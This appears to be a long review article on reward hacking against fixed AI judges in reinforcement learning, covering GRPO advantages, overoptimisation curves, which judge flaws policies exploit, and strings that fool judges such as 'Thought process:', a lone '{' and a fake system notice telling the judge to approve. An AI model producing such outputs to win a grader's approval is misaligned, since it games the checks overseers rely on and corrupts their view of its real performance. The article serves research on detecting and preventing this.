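# Training against fixed AI judges: how policies exploit them in text, code and images, and whether retrained, rotated or hidden judges prevent it

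## How an AI judge becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward. Often the reward comes from a second AI model, the judge, which takes the policy's output and returns a number or a verdict. A frozen judge stays unchanged while the policy trains against it. Every judge makes some errors, and the training procedure reinforces outputs that were rewarded by mistake just as it reinforces good work.

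### Why developers use judges

An AI judge can be useful even when a short program can do the scoring, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known one or running code against tests. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. They almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, typically because of a difference in form, such as "3 hours" where the reference answer was "180 minutes". They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. A policy trained with a small language model rechecking every rejected answer averaged 57.3% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

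Many goals can't be written as a rule. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a funny reply. Medical advice is also hard to reduce to a formula, because it has to be accurate, complete and suitably cautious all at once. People can recognise these qualities, but they can't grade as fast as training requires. In a small experiment from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a single run of a few hours needed 76,800 scores. Developers therefore use human judgement at the start, as training data or written instructions for the judge, and then leave the scoring to the judge.

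### Kinds of judge

The standard design in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the scalar reward model. Developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. OpenAI's InstructGPT got its reward this way, as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of preference:

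P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

A response that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge if developers give it instructions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had one such judge rate each response from 1 to 10 and rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a scale from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the score is 7.5, which gives the policy a finer signal than a whole number would. Liu and colleagues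 also tried judges that compare two responses at a time, and rewarded each response by the share of comparisons it won. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, and training took about six times as long.

Developers can also give the judge a reference answer. In mathematics and science, the judge then only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches the reference, and it usually returns accept or reject. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that it can also return a graded score. The reference makes judging easier, but a model still makes the comparison and can get it wrong.

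A rubric checker scores a response against separate criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong language model write 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each prompt, and a judge decide whether the response met each one. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important (0.7) and one optional (0.3), a response that meets the first two earns 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. In a variant, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating. Policies trained with this variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on a benchmark of medical conversations than policies trained on ratings given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test, so some of the gain could come from fitting that model's biases. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning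 to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of judge for image generators. Preference scorers start from models such as CLIP, which match pictures with text, and learn from human choices between images. Object detectors check whether the things named in the prompt appear in the picture. Vision-language models answer questions about the image or rate it directly. The preference scorer in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) learned from about 5 million pairs of human votes on the output of more than 100 image generators. Its developers randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation in the training images so that the score would depend less on these properties, but they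 still added a separate penalty for the exploits they had observed.

### One step of GRPO

Many recent experiments turn these scores into training with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each output with others written for the same prompt. One step runs as follows:

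1. The policy produces a group of outputs for one prompt. Eight is a common number; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. The judge scores each output.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the output's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an output with a negative advantage less likely. A limit called clipping keeps any single update small.

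For example, a judge might score a group of eight outputs, giving 1 to each it accepts and 0 to each it rejects. If it accepts one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The accepted output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each of the other seven gets about −0.35. If the judge accepts six, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.463, and each accepted output gets only about 0.54. Lyu and colleagues give the general formula for an accepted output's advantage as √(7(1 − q) / (8q)), where q is the fraction of the eight that the judge accepts.

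| Outputs accepted, of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

These figures depend partly on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. They use the version that divides by n − 1; dividing by n would give 2.65 and 0.58 instead of 2.47 and 0.54. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail, and that some researchers would drop this step. A lone success earns 4.6 times as much as each of six successes with this step, and 3.5 times as much without it.

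That lead is useful when the lone success is a correct solution to a hard problem. But suppose seven real attempts fail and the eighth output is a single opening brace, "{", which the judge wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues saw policies start producing this output during training. The brace receives 2.47, exactly what a correct solution would have received, and the policy becomes more likely to write it again. A scalar reward model gives graded scores instead of ones and zeros, but the arithmetic is the same, so training reinforces any output the judge scores above the group's average, whatever the reason for the score.

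### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking is a rise in the judge's score caused by the judge's errors rather than better outputs. To detect it, researchers need a second measure of quality that is not used as a reward, called the gold standard. In mathematics, the known answers can serve this purpose. Huang and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-4o, after checking that its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators. For open-ended writing, collecting enough human verdicts is expensive, and most work follows a design from 2022.

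In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge, in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the results to train smaller proxy judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a frozen proxy and tracked both judges' scores. Because the proxy's training labels all came from the gold judge, any gap between the two scores shows what the proxy failed to learn.

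The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Overoptimisation is the part of training after that peak, when the judge's score still rises but gold-standard quality declines. Reward hacking can begin before the peak, because part of the proxy's rise may be error even while the outputs are improving.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the distance the policy had moved from its starting point. They measured this with the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an output than its starting version did. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

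R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from optimising and the second the growing loss. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. For best-of-n sampling, where the policy itself stays as it is and the proxy merely picks the best of n outputs, the curve was R(d) = d (α − βd), which peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this second formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a gentler decline. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same distance, which is some evidence that the limit lay in the judge.

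Two mechanisms could contribute to such a curve. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus random noise, selecting for high scores would also select for noise that happened to raise the score, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers longer than anyone wants.

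The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the penalised reward as

judge's score − β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives output y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability at the start, and β, a different constant from the one above, sets the price. An output that has become a thousand times more likely costs 6.9β. The charge is the same for a better answer and for an empty trick, so a trick that raises the judge's score by more than the charge still pays. GRPO in its original form puts the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward.

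In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score without improving the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the settings. More recently, Liu and colleagues repeated the method with gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the gold judge. When they trained policies against smaller judges that score without reasoning first, the gold score again rose and then fell, and a KL penalty did not prevent this.

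If the penalty only sets how far the policy can move, developers need to know how far is safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit from the number of comparisons used to train the judge. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. Because the maximum gain depends on the logarithm of M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. The formula very closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. However, these experiments used best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting of outputs, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

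The gold judge is also a model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers choose one much larger than the proxy so that the proxy can't fully capture its preferences, just as it can't fully capture human ones. The method misses errors that both judges share, and Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. So although a falling gold score is good evidence of reward hacking, a rising one is weaker evidence of quality.

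### Searched inputs and trained outputs

Much of the evidence that judges are easy to fool comes from tests outside training, in which an investigator writes strings, or has a program search for them, and counts how often the judge accepts them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, reports a search through the tokens a judge is likely to produce. With the strings it found, judges accepted more than 90% of wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats that as an upper bound. More realistic additions to an answer fooled judges built on Llama models 27.5% to 58% of the time, and judges built on Qwen and Gemma models at most 23%.

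Training can reinforce only what the policy writes, so an error in the judge that an investigator finds quickly, such as a string that earns a high score, may never turn up in a training run. Training can also reinforce habits of style that no one would list as an attack. In one case in the same review, researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a judge that scores each step of the reasoning. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that this share of the gain had depended on the wording.

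A judge can accept many bad answers in a test and still show no sign of being exploited in training. Huang and colleagues tested a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on answers made of empty symbols, and it accepted 23.6% of them. Yet no reward hacking appeared when they trained a policy with that model as judge. They then fine-tuned it into a more accurate judge, which accepted 29.5% of the same empty answers. After about 450 rounds of training against this version, the reward rose sharply. GPT-4o later judged the policy's answers much less favorably, and the policy was writing single characters and long runs of gibberish. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the first judge. Lyu and colleagues point to exposure, which is how often the policy already produces a given flaw multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

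A search can thus reveal a weakness in a judge, but it takes a training run to show that a policy exploits it. Testing a remedy also requires a training run. Developers can retrain the judge on the policy's latest outputs, have several judges vote or take turns, or keep one judge out of training to check the rest. Wolf and colleagues ask whether retraining resolves overoptimisation, postpones it or sets off a cycle of new exploits. The same question applies to the other remedies, because the policy may move on to an error that the new arrangement still rewards.

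## Which of a judge's errors a policy learns to exploit

A judge may have dozens of flaws, but a policy trained against it often exploits only one or two. A policy learns to exploit a flaw only if it produces the flawed output at least occasionally and the judge accepts that output more often than the policy's ordinary attempts. Many flaws don't meet both conditions.

### Errors that training leaves alone

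Some errors are random, meaning that the judge occasionally gives the wrong verdict whatever the output looks like. A policy can't learn to trigger such errors, so they mostly slow it down. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones at random, 70% of the signal remains. In an experiment described in the review, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and a policy with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when they reversed the reward on 30% of them.

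Other errors follow a pattern that the policy never finds. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) point out that strings attackers build by gradient search, including many gibberish suffixes, are usually far too improbable for a policy to sample. When they trained a small policy against a 30-billion-parameter judge, 88% of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted were empty. Huang and colleagues' policy did write gibberish, but it didn't need to find one particular string. Their judge accepted 10.6% of the meaningless strings they tested, so almost any nonsense had some chance of a reward.

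How common an output is at the start of training also affects what a policy learns from it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct work. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. In both cases the model learned a way of answering that went with the word.

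Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers disappeared before they could do harm. The checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict how much training would hurt the models. In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true value. Accepting only answers on one side of the true value removed about half of its wrong acceptances, but the trained models were worse, probably because the reward now pushed every estimate in the same direction.

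### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combined the two conditions in a number that developers can calculate before training. A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's outputs that consist of it. Multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern and by the number of samples in a training step, it gives the exposure, here expressed as the expected number of rewarded samples per step:

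exposure = samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Each of their training steps used 256 samples, 8 for each of 32 prompts. If 2% of the policy's outputs are a bare "{" and the judge accepts 90% of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.9, or about 4.6 rewarded samples per step. If the judge always accepts a pattern but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 outputs, the exposure is about 0.026 rewarded samples per step.

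To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 kinds of empty answer to 471 mathematics problems. The empty answers included "{", the single word "True", 1,000 random characters, and "Thought process:" with nothing after it. The gold standard was a separate program that compared the policy's answers with the known ones.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers planted the patterns. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with empty ones, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated these doses across them, so that every pattern had each dose once. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern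 from how readily a judge accepted it. They then measured the propensities and recorded every exposure score before training against the judges began.

The main experiment was 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Three of the runs were controls without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind rose at least 5 percentage points above its starting level and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

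In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure (false-positive rate times propensity). That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

The false-positive rate is still informative. Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates exploited from unexploited patterns across 24 of the runs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937, and the judge's general accuracy 0.379, which is worse than chance. Knowing which patterns the judge wrongly accepts therefore considerably narrows down which ones the policy might exploit, but which of those it does exploit depends on its own habits.

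These results help explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the less accurate model it came from. The two judges accepted similar shares of empty symbols on average, but a policy writes particular strings rather than an average mix of them. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. When the same three starting policies were trained against each judge, all three exploited the fine-tuned judge and one exploited the original. In that one case, the original judge's top exposure was also high enough to predict the exploitation.

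In each of six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more readily. Besides "{" and "Thought process:", they used a claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, a promise of a proof that never follows, and a fake system notice with an instruction to approve.

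| Pattern with higher exposure (propensity, false-positive rate) | Other pattern | Exposures | Higher-exposure pattern exploited at step | Other pattern exploited at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm claim (2.1%, 61%) | Promised proof (0.6%, 90%) | 3.33 and 1.35 | 60 | never |
| Algorithm claim (2.2%, 61%) | Promised proof (0.4%, 90%) | 3.37 and 0.89 | 50 | 70 |
| "{" (2.5%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%) | 4.33 and 1.46 | 40 | 50 |
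| "{" (2.6%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.6%, 86%) | 4.55 and 1.24 | 40 | 170 |
| Promised proof (1.4%, 90%) | System notice (1.9%, 30%) | 3.23 and 1.43 | 60 | never |
| Promised proof (1.6%, 90%) | System notice (2.0%, 30%) | 3.66 and 1.55 | 50 | never |

The higher-exposure pattern appeared first in all six runs. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two.

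### When exploitation begins

In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was ever exploited. A pattern that makes up 2% of outputs reaches this level if the judge accepts it 37.5% of the time. Above the threshold, higher exposure meant earlier exploitation. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the first exploited patterns is approximately

step at which exploitation begins = 281 / exposure^1.03

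The formula predicts that exploitation starts at about step 119 when exposure is 2.3, and at about step 58 when exposure is doubled to 4.6. This is probably because a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before the policy starts exploiting it, and a pattern rewarded twice as often per step reaches that number in half as many steps. The first exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times when exploitation began. The formula is only a rough guide, since exploitation in the six two-pattern runs began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

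### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues divided their problems into a hard set, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge's errors only on hard problems. On easy ones, even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 did not spread.

The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the empty answers to both hard and easy ones. The difference came from GRPO's group advantage, which is larger for an accepted output when few others in its group are accepted. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one. Without the division by the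 standard deviation, it would still have been about twice as large.

Rejections count too, because each one makes the pattern less likely. If F is the false-positive rate for the pattern and q the share of all responses that the judge accepts, the average advantage of the pattern is about

(F − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Suppose the judge accepts a pattern half the time. On hard problems with q = 0.2, the pattern's average advantage is 0.75, and training makes it more common. On easy problems with q = 0.65, its average advantage is −0.31, and training suppresses it. A pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's honest attempts, which usually succeed on easy problems. Average advantage multiplied by propensity was a slightly better predictor than exposure, scoring 0.993 on the same scale.

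However, the hard and easy sets also drew on different sources of problems, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets from a single source. The difference in acceptance rates did persist when they looked at one source alone.

### Blocking one pattern, and later takeovers

A developer who discovers an exploit might write a rule that rejects it. To test this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked this way. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily. This did not change which pattern the policy exploited first, because the policy had exploited a different pattern first in the original runs.

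In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one. Exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than it had without the block. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one run. In the other, it predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all responses in that run, so the notice had almost no advantage and did not spread. The policy exploited a false claim of certainty instead. Overall, exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

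Policies sometimes exploited a second pattern after the first, even when no pattern was blocked. This happened in six runs: two from the main experiment, one with a blocked pattern and three with two planted patterns. In the last three, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure at the start was only 0.89 to 1.46, well below the level of 1.92.

The advantage formula explains how this can happen. At first, a pattern competes with ordinary answers, most of which fail on hard problems. Once "{" fills most of a group and the judge accepts it 69% of the time, q is close to 0.69. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, then scores above average, while the few remaining honest attempts mostly score below it. In all six runs, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. But the policy can switch only to a pattern it still produces. In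 one two-pattern run, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had already disappeared from the outputs, and the policy kept using the original exploit.

Exposure thus indicates which exploit to expect first, but the false-positive rate is a better guide to what may replace it. Both matter to a developer who repairs a judge one exploit at a time, because the next exploit may be a pattern that looked harmless before training.

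### How far the prediction carries

None of the three control runs showed any exploitation. Lyu and colleagues estimate that, without planted patterns, exposure would have started below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that their policies exploited first. Exploitation became more frequent with higher doses, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment shows which of several available flaws a policy learns to exploit, but not how often ordinary training makes such flaws available. It also covers only one small policy, one training algorithm and math problems with integer answers.

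Exploits don't always have to be planted. In the experiment with the 30-billion-parameter judge described above, half of the ten runs on one mathematics dataset collapsed even though nobody had supplied the policy with empty answers. Small amounts of contamination may also be enough. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of code, hacking examples made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data and caused the behaviour to resurface during reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes a policy on another model's outputs could import such examples without noticing.

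Hacking is harder to predict when the training setup changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the tests. Policies that hacked more often at the start did not always reach widespread hacking sooner. The onset also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of samples per prompt, and it varied between repeated runs of the same setup. Hacking came earlier with more samples per prompt and when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, so their threshold of 1.92 may not hold elsewhere. But ranking patterns within one run is a more modest task than predicting when hacking will begin across different setups.

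The type of flaw matters too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in rubric judges and found that the onset of exploitation varied substantially between biases. It attributes this to some biases being more closely tied to the task. An empty answer is easy to distinguish from real work, but a bias towards confident wording, for example, would also affect good answers. Counting separate patterns would not capture such a bias well.

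### Errors that overrate an output

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares types of error directly, using a task in which a program can calculate the true quality of every output. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to work out exactly which features determine each decision. A policy with 4 billion parameters has to explain decisions by naming those features. Its true score falls if it leaves out features that matter or adds ones that don't.

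The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps against various faulty checkers. The exact checker also scored every output, but its scores did not affect the reward. Before training, the researchers measured each faulty checker's selection error, which is how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The policy's true score at the start was 0.731.

| Source of the reward | Selection error | True score after training (one or two runs) |
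|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Asks only if the named features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Asks only if the important features are present | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Looks only at the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses some similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

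Two of these checkers led to clear reward hacking. Neither penalized irrelevant features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In the two runs with the checker that tests whether the named features settle the decision, the average number of features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In one explanation, the policy named eight features when only three mattered. At the end of the first run, that checker's score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The policy could also discover padding easily because it already named five or six features before training.

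The checker that ignored the reasons had the highest selection error but left the policy almost unchanged. Nearly every output contained the correct decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all outputs in a group received the same reward, the advantages were zero, and the policy learned nothing. Random misreadings did about as much damage as padding, but the faulty checker's own score also fell short, so a developer would have had some warning.

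Using the language-model judge did no measurable harm. The score was 0.865, close to the average with the exact checker. But this was a single run, and the judge rarely ranked a worse explanation above a better one. Judges that make this error more often may be less safe.

In these runs, the loss of true quality was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that taught the policy anything. When that product was the same, checkers that scored explanations too high caused 2.3 times as much loss as those that scored them too low. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that a checker that overrates a behaviour the policy can reach draws the policy towards it, whereas one that underrates good work mainly wastes effort.

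When the researchers rebuilt the experiment in different software and with a second model, the effect had the same direction but was smaller. Training with the checker that rewarded padding lowered the true score in all ten runs, and clearly in seven. The loss compared with exact training was between 0.017 and 0.096, whereas it had averaged 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several possible reasons for the difference but could not explain it.

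### Errors that work on many prompts

A judge might accept "{" on nearly every problem, or it might accept the wrong answer 47 on just one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether this difference matters when the total number of errors stays the same. They trained a language model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. Answers could only be two-digit strings, which let them calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Only the number of problems that shared the same wrong answer varied.

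Before training, a rewarded answer had a 12.8% chance of being wrong. When the judge accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this chance to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the chance after training averaged 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below 12.8%. The difference was much larger with GRPO, where the chance fell by 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 points with a shared one.

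The reason is that all prompts share the same model parameters. When the checker accepts an answer on one problem, training also makes that answer more likely on other problems, and a rejection makes it less likely. A wrong answer tends to spread if the fraction of times the checker accepts it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. That pass rate rises during training, so an answer can spread early and decline later. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

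This fits with Lyu and colleagues' results. Their false-positive rate for a string is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it, and a string became more common only if that share was higher than the judge's general acceptance rate. It may also help explain why policies settle on all-purpose answers such as "{" more readily than on wrong numbers that a judge happens to accept once. The experiment is far from a realistic language model, though. The researchers planted the wrong answers, and the learning rate also affected whether a given answer became more or less common.

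Li and colleagues also compared two ways to repair a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one specific to that problem. The first repair made the checker reject the shared answer and the second made it reject the specific ones, so both eliminated the same number of errors. After training, the model was correct 98.7% of the time with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The checker's own score was at least 97% in every case, so no one could have told from the training curve which repair had worked.

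## What policies learn to write for judges of text

Exploits of text judges range from a single opening phrase to a well-argued false answer. Any reader can spot the crude ones, and a simple rule can block them, but the fluent ones resemble good work and some may also mislead people. Researchers have seen most of these exploits in training runs and know a few mainly from static probes (tests outside training).

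| Exploit | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An opener with nothing after it | "Thought process:" | A training run, then probes |
| Symbols or gibberish | "{" | Few training runs, many probes |
| Instructions to the judge | A fake system notice | Probes |
| Length, formatting or flattery | Headings and invented "Key context" sections | Training runs |
| Copying | Sentences taken from a source | Training runs |
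| Padding | Supported but irrelevant claims | Training runs |
| Persuasive falsehoods | A wrong answer with made-up evidence | Training runs, then tests with people |

### Openers with nothing after them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the first of these by accident. They were training a policy on questions with reference answers, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether each response matched the reference. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only solution openers, such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge consistently accepted them.

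Zhao and colleagues then tested which other judges make the same mistake, using ten fixed strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the three openers above, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They gave each judge every string as a response to questions from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two covering a wider range of subjects.

| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate on one benchmark | String with the highest rate |
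|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:" and "Solution" |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:" |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution" |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:" |
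| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space |
| Repaired judge, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | "Respuesta" |
| Repaired judge, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | Colon |

The 72-billion-parameter judge agreed closely with human graders on real answers, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o, which often serves as the gold standard in such research, accepted one of the openers on more than half of the questions in one benchmark.

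Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest, but it could hardly judge real answers. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Lyu and colleagues found that a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of their 14 empty patterns.

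Changing the judge's instructions gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a general reasoning benchmark. A judge that sees the question may check whether the reference answers it and pay too little attention to the response. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's overall rate to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

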